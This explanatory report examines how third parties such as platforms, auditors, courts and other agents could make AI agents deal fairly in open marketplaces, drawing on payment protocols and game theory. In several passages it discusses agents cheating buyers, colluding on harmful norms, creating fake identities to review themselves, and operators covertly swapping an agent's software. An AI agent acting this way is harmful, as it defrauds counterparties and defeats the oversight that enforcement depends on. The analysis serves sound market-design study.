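# Third-Party Enforcement of Fair Dealing Among AI Agents in Open Marketplaces

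## Third-party enforcement and agent marketplaces

Third-party enforcement occurs when someone outside a deal upholds the rules that govern it. Examples include a court that orders a cheat to pay damages, a marketplace that suspends a dishonest seller, and a trader who refuses to deal with a person who cheated somebody else. Human trade between strangers depends heavily on this kind of enforcement. AI agents now buy, sell and negotiate for people and companies, often with agents whose owners they know nothing about. It is an open question whether third parties can make these agents deal fairly too.

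### The trade in a data file

A buyer's agent might need a file of last month's freight prices. The file is worth 14 to the buyer and costs the seller 6 to make, and the two sides agree on a price of 10. If the seller delivers, each side gains 4, but if the seller takes the money and sends nothing, it keeps all 10.

| Outcome | Buyer | Seller | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |
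| Honest trade | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Seller takes the money, delivers nothing | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Buyer keeps the file and gets the money back | 14 | −6 | 8 |

A seller who cheats gains 10, which is 6 more than it would gain by being honest. The buyer loses the same 10, so the trade creates no value, whereas an honest trade would have created 8. If buyers cannot tell sellers apart beforehand, they avoid an average loss only when at least five in seven sellers are honest. Below that, buyers do better to stay away, and honest sellers lose business along with the cheats. Buyers can cheat too, as the last row of the table shows, for instance by making a false complaint to get a refund.

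Trades roughly like this already happen. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes agents haggling over whether a piece of data should cost 50 or 75 cents.

In this setting, an *agent* is software driven by a language model that can make deals and payments in a market on someone's behalf. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*. Its *operator* is whoever runs it and can change its model, instructions, tools and memory. A company that runs its own purchasing agent is both principal and operator, while a shopper who uses a personal agent hosted by a technology company is only the principal. An *open marketplace* is a market that agents of unrelated operators can enter with little or no screening.

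If an agent pays for a file that never arrives, it can demand its money back, complain, or buy elsewhere next time. The buyer is the second party to the trade, and everyone else who might act is a third party. Other agents can refuse to deal with the seller. The platform that lists the seller can suspend or fine it. An auditor can buy files from many sellers, check them, and publish the results. A court can order the seller's operator to pay damages.

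All of these responses depend on a *norm*, a shared rule of conduct, such as "deliver what the buyer paid for", whose breach others are prepared to penalise. A *sanction* is the penalty they impose for a breach, such as a fine, a bad rating, suspension or a refusal to trade. Sanctions work by *deterrence*, meaning that the prospect of a later penalty discourages a breach now. *Prevention* makes the breach impossible or stops it before it takes effect, as when a platform holds the buyer's 10 until the file has arrived.

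### How agents find and pay each other

The buyer's agent first has to find a seller. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google launched in April 2025, an agent publishes an agent card, a short machine-readable profile that lists its abilities and contact address. Any other agent can look up the card and hand over a task without human involvement, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) explains. The card sits at a known address on the operator's web domain or in a registry's catalogue, according to A2A's *Agent discovery*. Under a newer specification, described in Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, organisations publish whole catalogues of their agents and tools under their own domain names, and registries index the catalogues. heise online's *Agentic Resource Discovery* compares these registries to a search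 engine and lists the specification as a version 0.9 draft. After finding a seller and before paying it, some agents can also consult the public registries of ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard. These registries cover agents' identities, feedback about them and checks of their work. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, place ERC-8004 between the communication protocols and the payment protocols.

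Separate protocols handle payment, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* sorts them by task. Google and Shopify's Universal Commerce Protocol connects agents to ordinary shops. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the principal approved. x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) serve software that buys small digital services, including those sold by other agents. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase created x402 and gave it to a foundation that began work in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe (Linux Foundation, 2026). Mastercard had launched its own service for payments between agents a month earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

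Coinbase's *How x402 Works* describes the order of events in an x402 payment, which matters for the file trade. The buyer's agent requests the file over the web, and the seller's server replies with a price and the status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs a payment and sends the request again with the signature attached. The server checks the payment, either by itself or through a facilitator, a service that verifies payments and submits them to a blockchain. The server sends the file only after the payment settles. The seller therefore has its 10 before the buyer has anything, and the last step, sending the file, depends on the seller alone.

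The buyer also cannot easily get the money back. Payments under x402's fixed-price and metered schemes are irreversible once settled, with no chargebacks, which Coinbase acknowledges "puts the burden on buyers to choose who they pay". To give a refund, the seller must choose to make a new transfer. MPP's *Refunds* likewise describes a basic flow in which the money moves immediately and any refund happens outside the protocol.

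### Five things enforcement needs

For a third party to do anything about the missing file, someone has to observe the conduct, attribute it to a party, judge it against a norm and impose a sanction. The sanction then has to change what that party or others do. Any of these steps can fail, and one failure is enough to make enforcement ineffective.

The blockchain record shows that a payment of 10 moved from one address to another, but not whether the seller sent a file in return. If no file arrives, the buyer's agent knows, but everyone else must rely on its report. If the seller sends a file of invented freight prices, even the buyer may not find out for weeks. An optional extension to x402 has the seller's server sign both the offer and the receipt, which would give outsiders some evidence to examine, but Coinbase's software kit leaves it off by default.

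Attribution can be difficult even when everyone accepts that the seller sent nothing. The money went to a wallet address, which an agent, an operator, a principal and perhaps a separate developer may all have a connection to. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats accountability for a bad transaction as unsettled among many parties, including the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and the card issuer. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, raises the more basic problem of how to confirm who or what is on the other end. Identity credentials are meant to solve this problem. The wrong party can also be blamed, as when an attacker briefly takes over an honest seller's agent and the seller is left with the bad record.

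**Judgement.** "Deliver what the buyer paid for" is clear enough when nothing arrives, but much less clear when the file arrives with prices that are six weeks old. The buyer calls it worthless, the seller replies that the listing never promised fresh data, and whoever decides needs to know what the two sides agreed. AP2 helps somewhat, since the merchant signs the cart as a commitment to fulfil it and the buyer's signed approval can serve as evidence in a dispute. But neither signature shows whether the freight prices are right. If the judge believes every complaint, a dishonest buyer gains 14 and an honest seller loses 6, as in the table's last row.

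**Sanction** requires someone with both the means and a reason to penalise the seller. The victim can stop buying, which costs the seller at most 4 for each honest sale it would have made, and nothing if it only ever meant to cheat. A court could do more, but hardly anyone sues over 10. Other agents lost nothing in the trade, and spreading the word takes some effort. That leaves the platform, and some platforms do not penalise cheats. Coinbase's Bazaar is a searchable list of services that accept x402 payments, which a service joins by completing one successful paid call. Coinbase tells users to treat it as "a catalog, not an endorsement" and provides no delisting mechanism. A service that loses its traffic sinks in the search results and eventually drops out of them, but a cheat that keeps finding new buyers may keep its traffic.

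**Effect.** Even a sanction that lands may be too small. Let *p* be the probability that a breach makes it through the first four steps, and *S* the size of the sanction. Cheating then brings the seller 10 − *pS* on average, against 4 for honesty, so deterrence requires

*pS* > 6.

If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, *p* is about 0.41 and the sanction has to be nearly 15, about 1.5 times what the seller took. A forced refund of 10 is enough only when *p* exceeds 0.6.

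The inequality also assumes that someone on the seller's side weighs the figures and acts on them. An agent can't learn from a fine if its operator clears its memory after every session. For the fine to matter, the operator has to notice it and change the agent's instructions, or other agents have to look up the record and buy elsewhere. If the operator can start again under a new agent name, the fine may lead to neither response.

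Prevention avoids much of this chain, because if the money and the file change hands at the same moment or not at all, nobody has to trace or punish the seller. In July 2026 Coinbase still mentioned escrow, which holds a payment until a condition is met, only as something that a future x402 specification could add. Its facilitator already screens the payer and recipient against the US government's sanctions lists and other risk signals before settlement, and if it declines the payment, the buyer keeps the money. But a seller that passes this screening can still send an empty file. Buyers can set spending caps for their own agents, which limit the loss but don't prevent it. Even with escrow, a person or program still has to decide whether the file that arrived is the one the buyer ordered before the payment goes to the seller.

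### How agent markets differ from human ones

Marketplaces for people have found workable ways to deal with cheating between strangers, but several features of agent markets make it risky to copy those methods unchanged.

One difficulty for enforcement is speed, since an x402 payment settles in about a second. A seller that cheats one buyer per second and goes unnoticed for an hour collects 36,000, where honest trade would have earned it 14,400. A platform that deals with every complaint within a day would be fast by human standards but much too late to prevent this.

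Agents had made more than 138 million payments on a single blockchain, Base, by October 2026, according to a Chainalysis count reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). People cannot review trades at that scale, and the sums are too small to justify their wages. The observers and judges will therefore mostly have to be software, which will make its own errors. However, software can check every sale where a human inspector would sample a few, and a buyer's agent can look up a seller's record before each purchase.

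Agents are also easy to copy. A human trader who loses a good reputation has to live with the loss or go to some trouble to escape it, whereas an operator can start a hundred copies of an agent with a bad reputation, each with the same model and instructions but no history.

An operator can also change an agent without buyers seeing it. Between sales, it can swap the model or rewrite the instructions while the agent's name, card and ratings stay the same. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that the A2A standard does not describe what an agent does inside its own process. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, operators have been able to sign their agent cards cryptographically. The signature helps establish whose card it is, but it does not show what software will answer the next request. A change of owner can be just as hard to notice because, as Xiong and colleagues explain, an ERC-8004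 identity is a token that its holder can transfer. An agent's good record may therefore have been earned by what was effectively a different agent.

Finally, many agents may run on the same model, and the buyer's, seller's and auditor's agents can all be copies of it with different instructions. Invented freight prices that look plausible to the buyer's agent would then probably look plausible to the auditor's, and ten agents vouching for a seller could be much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions. Human witnesses share prejudices too, but seldom to this degree. An update to the model could also change how a large part of the market behaves overnight, for better or worse.

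### The question and the evidence

Much of the new payment infrastructure addresses a different problem from the one in the file trade. AP2's signed records, for instance, concern whether the principal authorised the purchase. Authorisation has become a more pressing concern since version 0.2 of the protocol, which lets agents pay with no human present, as Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains. In the file trade, the buyer authorised the purchase and the payment was valid, but the file never came. The question is whether other agents, platforms, auditors or courts can make sellers deliver in a market like this, and how much this would burden honest traders.

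Game theory comes first because it gives the conditions under which sanctions can work among traders who may never meet again. Most of those conditions require that a bad record stay with the party who earned it, so results on easily replaced identities follow. The section then covers experiments on whether human bystanders will pay to punish a stranger's wrongdoing, and field evidence from online marketplaces and auditors on how well ratings and inspections work when money is at stake. These findings apply to agents only as far as the differences above allow, so evidence on language models comes next. It includes experiments that make them the punishers, then simulated markets, some with false reports and dishonest platforms. Measurements of live agent registries and trades follow. Proposals for agent identity, deposits and liability come last so that they can be judged against the earlier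 evidence.

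## Game theory of enforcement among strangers

A victim's boycott does not hurt a seller who would never have met that victim again. The seller loses business only if later buyers, whom it has not harmed, also refuse to trade with it. *Ostracism* is the refusal of the rest of the market to trade with a known cheat, and game theory gives fairly exact conditions under which it works.

### When ostracism is enough

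Suppose the seller of freight prices meets a new buyer at every trade. Whether honesty is more profitable than cheating then depends on two numbers. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is what one unit of money from the next trade is worth to the seller today. It is below 1 because the seller may be impatient and there may be no next trade. The second number, *q*, is the probability that a later buyer knows the seller cheated and refuses to pay.

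An honest seller earns 4 per trade, which adds up to 4/(1 − *d*) in today's money. A seller who always cheats takes 10 from the first buyer and 10 from every later buyer who has not heard, for a total of

10 + 10(1 − *q*)*d*/(1 − *d*).

Honesty pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *d* gives 4 ≥ 10 − 10*qd*, or

*qd* ≥ 0.6.

At *d* = 0.9, honest trade is worth 40 to the seller, and *q*, the share of later buyers who know about the cheating, must be at least two thirds for the seller to deliver. Cheating is worth 55 if half of them know, so the seller cheats, but 28 if four in five know, so the seller delivers.

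No amount of publicity helps when *d* is below 0.6. If *d* reflects only the chance of another trade, such a seller expects fewer than two and a half trades in all. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this literature, gives the standard condition for a market in which everyone sees everything: the one-off gain from cheating must not exceed the discounted value of the cooperation the cheat would lose. For the file trade, this again means a *d* of at least 0.6. The number of traders does not appear in the condition, so a large market is in principle no harder to police than a small one. The difficulty is getting *q* high enough when hardly anyone sees a given trade.

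The calculation assumes that the seller keeps one identity, serves one buyer at a time and never gets a bad record by mistake, and that every buyer who knows about the cheating stays away. If a share *e* of later buyers wrongly refuse an honest seller, honesty becomes less attractive and the condition tightens to *d*(*q* − 0.4*e*) ≥ 0.6. With *e* at 10% and *d* at 0.9, *q* must rise from 67% to about 71%.

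The least realistic assumption is that *q* stays constant, since news takes time to spread. Suppose instead that nobody learns of the cheating until the seller has cheated *n* buyers, and then everyone does. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating if *dⁿ* is at least 0.6. At *d* = 0.9, buyers must therefore find out after at most four victims. The seller in the previous section, who cheats one buyer per second and goes unnoticed for an hour, would have to expect about 7,000 sales in all, or nearly two hours of business, for honesty to be more profitable. A warning that slow can still deter an agent that plans to trade for months, but not one that plans to leave within an hour.

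### Contagion and labels

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows two ways a community can keep its members honest. One, contagion, needs no records. Traders meet in random pairs, know only what has happened to them, and play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. Everyone starts honest. A trader who meets a cheat begins cheating everybody, the partners it cheats do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the trader who started it. If traders are patient enough, the prospect of this collapse keeps them all honest, even though most would never learn who cheated first.

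Contagion spreads fast because the number of affected traders grows exponentially at first. But it mostly punishes innocent traders. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) also quotes Kandori's warning that "a little bit of noise" would make cooperation break down completely. In a market of software agents, one server failure after payment could start the contagion. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that cooperation enforced by contagion can survive rare, independent errors if the traders have some way to start afresh.

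Traders who always cheat, whatever the consequences, are a more serious problem. Sugaya and Wolitzky model a market in which each trader has a small, independent chance of being one. In a large anonymous market, cooperation then all but disappears, however patient the other traders are, because a rational trader can always imitate the habitual cheats. Nobody knows how many cheats there are, so one more hardly changes how the rest of the market behaves. Smaller groups do better, and the best size is on the order of one divided by the share of habitual cheats. If one trader in a hundred always cheats, that suggests groups of very roughly a hundred. These results weaken the case for relying on contagion in open marketplaces.

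Even where contagion works, it suits small dealings best. Fudenberg and Wolitzky study a version that tolerates some noise and find that its benefits shrink faster than those of a fixed partnership as errors become more common or cheating becomes more tempting.

Kandori's other solution gives each trader a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes by a fixed rule according to the trader's conduct. Labels let the community achieve any mutually beneficial outcome and punish only the offender. A public record of feedback about an agent is such a label.

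Traders need more than the ability to recognise one another. If they never share information, each learns about only one partner per trade, and keeping track of everyone in a market of a million would take on the order of a million trades. Wolitzky reports that with habitual cheats around, cooperation fails unless traders look about that far ahead. If partners exchange blacklists before they trade, it is enough to look ahead many times the logarithm of the market's size, which is about 14 for a million traders. These figures are only orders of magnitude. A market-wide statistic, such as the share of files that never arrive, is a poor substitute for blacklists because a single seller barely changes it.

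The rule for changing labels must also distinguish a justified refusal from a breach. A seller who withholds a file from a buyer notorious for false refund claims looks like a cheat to anyone who does not know the buyer's history. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, calls this the punishment dilemma. When each trader keeps private opinions of the others, traders who punish cheats end up with reputations close to those of the cheats. A shared record reduces the problem, provided it includes the reason for a refusal.

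### A judge without police

Someone has to keep such a record and decide what goes into it. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modelled a judge who does both, based on the private courts of medieval merchants. The judge cannot seize goods or jail anyone, and traders pay damages only if they choose to. No two traders in the model meet twice, and without the judge they would know nothing about each other's past, so everybody would cheat at every opportunity.

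The judge changes this through six steps. The table applies them to the file trade, assuming that a query to the judge costs 0.5, a complaint costs 2, the judge orders a cheat to pay 10, and *d* is 0.9.

| Step | What happens | Why it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Each side pays 0.5 to ask whether the other has unpaid judgments | The trade brings 4, and a trader who skips the query cannot complain later, so its partner would cheat it |
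| Trade | Both sides deal honestly if both records are clean | Honesty brings 4, while cheating brings 10 less the award of 10 |
| Complaint | A cheated trader pays 2 to bring the case | The award is 10 |
| Judgment | The judge awards 10 if the complaint is valid | Query fees pay the judge |
| Payment | The cheat chooses whether to pay | Paying 10 preserves future trade worth 31.5 |
| Record | The judge keeps any unpaid judgment on file for good | Later traders who ask can avoid the cheat |

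The figure of 31.5 is the honest gain of 4 minus the query fee, all multiplied by *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 9 here. It is the upper limit on the award. If the judge awarded more, the seller would do better to leave the market than to pay. Victims would foresee this and stop complaining, so the judge would no longer hear about cheats. An award below 6 would leave cheating profitable, and one below 2 would also not be worth a complaint.

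This ceiling limits the previous section's conclusion that a larger sanction can make up for a low chance of being caught. A judge without police cannot impose a sanction larger than the value of the seller's future business. If the maximum sanction is 31.5 and the seller gains 6 from cheating, sanctions won't deter cheating when fewer than about one breach in five leads to a judgment. If the seller can return under a free new name, keeping its old business is worth little to it, so the ceiling falls towards zero.

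Checking a partner's record helps the whole market because it gives traders a reason to keep their records clean, but a single trader might prefer to save the fee. Milgrom and colleagues solve this with a query rule, which lets only traders who have checked their partner's record bring a complaint. The partner can see whether a trader has checked and will cheat one who has not. Each trader therefore checks for selfish reasons, and this keeps the record effective for everyone else.

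If everyone follows the rules, the judge never hears a case and the only expense is the queries. The cost of complaining still matters. If a complaint cost 20, the award would have to be at least 20, and the seller would pay it only if *d* were about 0.85 or more. With cheap complaints and an award of 6, a *d* of 0.63 is enough, slightly above the 0.6 that ostracism needs when everyone has full information for free.

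The arrangement can work even under poor conditions. In one of the paper's numerical examples, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, a query costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and the victim receives only half of any damages paid. Honest trade is still an equilibrium if *d* is at least 0.9.

All of this assumes an honest judge. A corrupt one could threaten to report a false judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist this even if they can't tell anyone else about the threat. Each trader expects a judge who has been paid once to demand more every time, so paying destroys the value of all future trade. In the file example, a seller who gives in could at best cheat one more buyer and make 9.5 minus the bribe, while one who refuses misses one trade but keeps future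 trade worth 31.5. The judge gets no bribe and loses the query fee, so the threat isn't worth making.

Bribes from guilty traders are harder to prevent, and the paper leaves this problem unsolved. A seller with an unpaid judgment could offer the judge a share of what it would make from the next victim if the judge hid the record. Both would gain, and the victim would not yet know there was anything to complain about. In the file trade, they could split up to 9.5, while query fees from both sides total only 1 per trade. The judge would stay honest only if traders would notice that clean records had become unreliable and stop buying them. A marketplace that earns commissions from its sellers faces much the same temptation.

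The history behind the model is disputed. In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens tests the story of a special merchants' law against evidence of how medieval trade worked, and argues that there was little room or need for such a law. The mathematics does not depend on the history, but the model should not count as evidence that such a system once ran successfully on reputation alone. Even according to the paper that presents the model, the fairs of Champagne controlled who could enter and locked up merchants caught cheating, which is more than most agent registries can do.

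The model also has only one judge and one market. Milgrom and colleagues point out that a merchant could cheat at a small fair and return to Champagne with a clean record. Similarly, an agent with a bad record in one registry can start with a clean one in another, unless the registries share their records.

### Whether victims tell the truth

In the Law Merchant model, victims have a reason to complain because they can collect damages. Without damages, ostracism depends on victims warning others without compensation, and they may have a reason to keep quiet. Ali and Miller (2016) explain this in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* with three partners, Ann, Bob and Carol, who meet in pairs at random times. At each meeting, both partners choose an effort *a*, which lowers their own payoff by *a*² and gives the other *a* + *a*². If both work, each nets *a*. A partner who shirks while the other works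 gets *a* + *a*². Partners can hide what happened in earlier meetings, but they cannot make anything up.

Suppose three people work in pairs, and the future of a relationship in which both partners work at effort *a* is worth *a* today. If only the wronged partner punishes shirking, a shirker gains *a*² and loses *a*, so partners can sustain an effort of at most 1. The usual argument for ostracism is that if the third person automatically learned of every offence, a shirker would lose both relationships, and partners could sustain an effort of 2.

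Now suppose they rely on voluntary reports and work at an effort of 1.25. Ann shirks on Bob, and Bob meets Carol. If he tells her, they both drop Ann for good. Carol then knows that Bob has only one relationship left to lose, so she works at only 1, and cooperation with her is worth 2 to him in total. If he says nothing, Carol works at 1.25, and Bob can shirk on her and collect about 2.8, so he keeps quiet. The same reasoning applies to any effort above 1, and Ali and Miller prove in general that permanent ostracism with voluntary reports can do no better than pairs who police themselves.

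Temporary ostracism supports more cooperation than permanent ostracism does. If Ann will eventually be allowed back, Bob wants to be in good standing when she returns, so he has more to lose by cheating Carol. Under the assumption above about the value of the future, four traders are enough for the proof. In Ali and Miller's construction, each offender returns at a separate random time, and the gain in cooperation disappears if they all return together.

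Public records of meetings can also restore permanent ostracism. If Carol can see that Ann and Bob met, she can treat Bob's silence about the meeting as a bad sign, which pushes him to disclose what happened. Payments on a public blockchain provide this kind of timestamp. But Ali and Miller add that the remedy fails if the meeting time is all anyone can verify, because Ann and Bob would then both claim that all went well. A ledger that shows the payment of 10 but not the delivery of the file has the same problem, at least between traders who could each cheat the other.

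In the file trade, by contrast, the buyer pays first. Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, study this order of events and reach a much more hopeful result. A buyer who underpays gets no goods, so it gains nothing by cheating. Sellers therefore do not need to worry about how much the buyer has to lose elsewhere, and they treat it the same whatever it reports. The buyer then has no reason to lie, and permanent ostracism works as well as it would if everyone had to tell the truth. Their condition for an honest seller has the same form as the one for *q* and *d* above, except that *q* rises as the news spreads from one trader to the next. Paying first exposes x402 buyers to theft, but it also makes their reports more reliable.

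This result may not fully carry over to AI agents. It disappears if traders both buy and sell, as many agents do, for instance when they buy raw data and sell analysis. It also relies on buyers being indifferent between reporting and staying silent, so even a little effort or expense, or a fear of retaliation, could keep them quiet unless someone rewards them for reporting. Rival sellers may also gain from false reports about one another. Only buyers' reports would then be useful, and news would travel more slowly.

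Buyers can also use the threat of a bad report for extortion. At *d* = 0.9, an honest seller's future trade is worth 36. If one bad report could end that trade, the seller would rather give away a file, at a cost of 6, than risk it. A dishonest buyer can demand more for withholding a report if that report would do more damage. Ali and Miller cite work by Barron and Guo in which such threats can make cooperation collapse.

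### Who pays for punishment

Even a truthful victim may not bother to report. Reporting won't recover the 10, and the warning benefits other people. If a report takes effort worth 0.1 and saves five later buyers from the same loss, they gain 50 in total, while the victim loses 0.1. *Second-order free-riding* means benefiting from the order that punishment creates while leaving the work of punishing to others. *The Evolution of Norms* states the problem this way: "Why, after all, should A punish B for what B did to C?" The same problem arises when language models are the punishers.

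Refusing to trade is easy in the file market, because a buyer who knows that a seller will cheat saves 10 by staying away. Refusing is harder when the cheater still has something to offer. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) shows that the threat of expulsion can still work when the remaining members of a group also lose by expelling someone, although their loss makes the threat less believable. The only seller of a certain kind of freight data might keep its customers despite a bad record, because they would lose access to the data by leaving.

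Finding out who has cheated is often the bigger expense. *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement* (Ahn and Suominen, 1999) models a market in which buyers can ask other buyers about a seller's past. If asking is free, a fairly small circle of contacts is enough to sustain high quality. The circle grows only with the square root of the market's size, so in a market of a million it would contain fewer than about a thousand others. But if asking costs something and the market is large, some sellers supply poor quality in every equilibrium. This is probably because buyers in a perfectly honest market would have no reason to pay for information, and sellers could cheat once buyers stopped paying. Software should reduce this problem by making queries very cheap, but someone still has to test the files and write the reports.

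Agents that are too trusting also do damage. In the models that Pires describes, artificial agents mix with people who adopt whichever strategy is most successful. Agents that cooperate with everyone lead more of these people to cheat, because cheats benefit from dealing with them, while agents that cooperate only with partners in good standing lead fewer to cheat. An operator who instructs a purchasing agent to be agreeable to everyone may therefore make other buyers worse off, even if its own agent is rarely harmed.

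One remedy is to leave punishment to specialists. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, compare punishment by the community with punishment by dedicated enforcers, who need incentives of their own. If the enforcers are effective enough, the best arrangement is for them alone to punish ordinary offences, and for the community to give them a reason to do so by withdrawing its cooperation if they fail to act. A marketplace would then fine or suspend the seller of the empty file, and traders would leave the marketplace if it failed to do so.

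In 1986, Robert Axelrod proposed another remedy, which he called a *metanorm*, where traders also punish those who fail to punish cheats. If a trader loses 1 point by punishing a cheat, but has more than a one-in-four chance of losing 4 points by looking away, the trader expects to lose less by punishing. Axelrod tested the idea in a simulation where each player's boldness set how often it broke the norm, and its vengefulness set how often it punished. Successful players' traits spread to later generations, with occasional random changes.

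The simulation made the metanorm easier to sustain than a real market would, because a single trait, vengefulness, governed both kinds of punishment. No player could punish cheats but spare those who failed to punish them. Without that link, players could free-ride by punishing cheats and leaving others to punish the non-punishers, which raises the question of who would punish these free riders.

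Later tests weakened the result further. In *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues report that norms in Axelrod's model collapse in long runs, which they attribute to noise from constantly replacing and mutating players. They also object that everyone in the model can see every breach, punishment and failure to punish. In their version, agents interact in pairs, learn from their own gains and losses, and adjust the severity of each punishment to the offender's record. Reputation makes up for much of the direct experience that an agent lacks when its partners keep changing.

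An agent market could provide some of the visibility that metanorms depend on. If payments are public, anyone can see which buyers still deal with a blacklisted seller and can refuse to deal with those buyers. The same visibility would make mistakes more harmful, since one false blacklist entry could lead others to refuse to deal with the seller's customers as well as the seller.

### Norms that harm the market

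Punishment can sustain a norm whether or not the norm does any good. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proved this in 1992 for "moralistic" strategies, which follow a norm, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish. If the penalties are severe enough and these strategies are already common, they can make almost any behaviour stable, including behaviour that is costly to each individual and useless to the group.

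If a trader loses 3 by following a norm and 5 by being punished for breaking it, everyone follows it. Nobody then has to punish anyone, so traders using the moralistic strategy lose no more than those who simply obey. This result holds whether or not the norm benefits anyone.

Ostracism could enforce "never sell freight data for less than 10" just as well as "deliver what the buyer paid for". A seller who undercut its rivals would then lose access to the data suppliers and agents that the group controls, as would anyone who kept dealing with it, and buyers would pay too much indefinitely. Sellers could also agree to refuse any buyer who has ever published a bad review. That norm would be just as stable, and it would cut off the information that ostracism depends on.

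## Cheap identities and replaceable agents

The calculations in the previous section assumed that a seller keeps one name. On an open registry, a seller can drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one (*whitewashing*). An operator can also run many names at once and use each to praise the others (a *Sybil attack*). A seller that keeps its name can still replace the software behind it.

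### Why free names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how much a market loses when traders can take new names for free. In its model, traders meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders earn 1 each, a trader who cheats an honest partner earns 2 while the partner loses 1, and two cheats earn nothing. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is behind it. After each period, a fixed share of traders leaves and newcomers replace them.

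If traders can't change their names, a mild rule keeps everyone honest. Each trader deals fairly with all others, including newcomers, except those who broke the rule last period. A trader who cheats gains 1 in one period and loses 2 in the next. If traders can take new names for free, the cheat avoids that loss by returning as a newcomer, whom everyone treats fairly.

As with contagion, a market-wide punishment would hurt a cheater under any name, but honest mistakes would keep triggering it. Friedman and Resnick show that treating newcomers more harshly works better. Established traders cheat newcomers part of the time, and newcomers who tolerate this and behave well become established. A cheater who takes a new name has to go through the same treatment again.

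Honest newcomers bear these costs too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. To deter cheating, starting again must cost at least as much as cheating brings in. If a tenth of the traders leave each period, the average trader earns about 0.95 per period instead of 1, and if a quarter leave, about 0.86. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other convention does noticeably better in a large market where mistakes are rare but never absent. A good deal of cooperation therefore survives when names are free, but a market of agents, where names may come and go within days, would probably lose more of it than a market of people.

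### What an entry fee has to cost

The market can also charge newcomers openly. Suppose that the seller of the freight file must pay *F* for a name, and that buyers learn of any cheating before the next sale. A seller who cheats earns 6 more today but has to buy a new name next period, which costs *dF* in today's money. Honesty pays if

*dF* ≥ 6.

At *d* = 0.9, the fee must be at least 6.67. An honest seller pays it once and keeps 33.33 of the 40 its trade is worth.

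A fee of 10, the full price of the file, would work even if the registry had no information about how patient sellers are, because a cheat would spend as much on each name as it took from the buyer. An honest seller would find that fee worth paying only if its *d* were at least 0.6, which is also the threshold for ostracism when everyone hears of every breach. The fee therefore keeps impatient sellers out rather than making them honest.

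The fee has to grow in proportion to the trade. The table keeps *d* at 0.9 and scales the other figures with the price.

| Price of the largest trade | Extra gain from cheating | Fee needed | What an honest seller of 10-unit files has left of its 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 39.67 |
| 10 | 6 | 6.67 | 33.33 |
| 100 | 60 | 66.67 | −26.67 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 666.67 | −626.67 |

A single fee therefore works badly in a market where trades vary widely in size. A fee that protects a sale at 100 drives away the seller of 10-unit files, while a fee of 6.67 lets a seller build a good record on cheap files and then cheat on an expensive one. Friedman and Resnick find a similar problem with rich and poor traders. In their example, money matters a hundred times more to the poor than to the rich, and traders stay for ten periods on average. The fee would have to exceed 100 to deter the rich,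 but a poor trader can expect to earn only about 10 before leaving. A registry could partly solve this by capping the value of each name's trades at the amount its fee covers.

Slow detection also raises the fee needed to deter cheating. The seller that cheats one buyer per second and goes unnoticed for an hour makes 21,600 more than it would by trading honestly, so a new name would have to cost at least that much. Hardly any honest seller of freight data would pay it.

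Instead of paying a fee, newcomers can sell cheaply at first, as Friedman and Resnick observe of new sellers on eBay. If the seller's first file goes for 3.33, it gives up 6.67, which affects its incentives in the same way as the fee. But a dishonest seller can avoid this loss by registering a second agent, buying its own file for 3.33 and leaving a good review, because the discount then goes to itself. Friedman and Resnick's model excludes this because partners meet at random and the public history is true. A fee paid to the registry also guards against it, as long as the seller doesn't control the registry.

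### Counting names without an authority

To stop sellers from reviewing themselves, a market needs a way to tell whether two names belong to the same party. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proves how hard this is without a central authority. The paper concerns computers whose only information about each other comes from messages. Without a trusted agency to consult, a computer can check a new identity only by testing it directly or by relying on identities it has already accepted.

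The test has to be a task that two machines could do but one could not, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. An operator with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest participant can still pass it under a thousand names. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, because otherwise one machine could pass it for any number of names, one after another.

Vouching makes it harder to keep out false identities. If three accepted members are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets three names accepted can use them to admit any number of others. If honest members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with very little computing power can exploit this by showing each group a different name.

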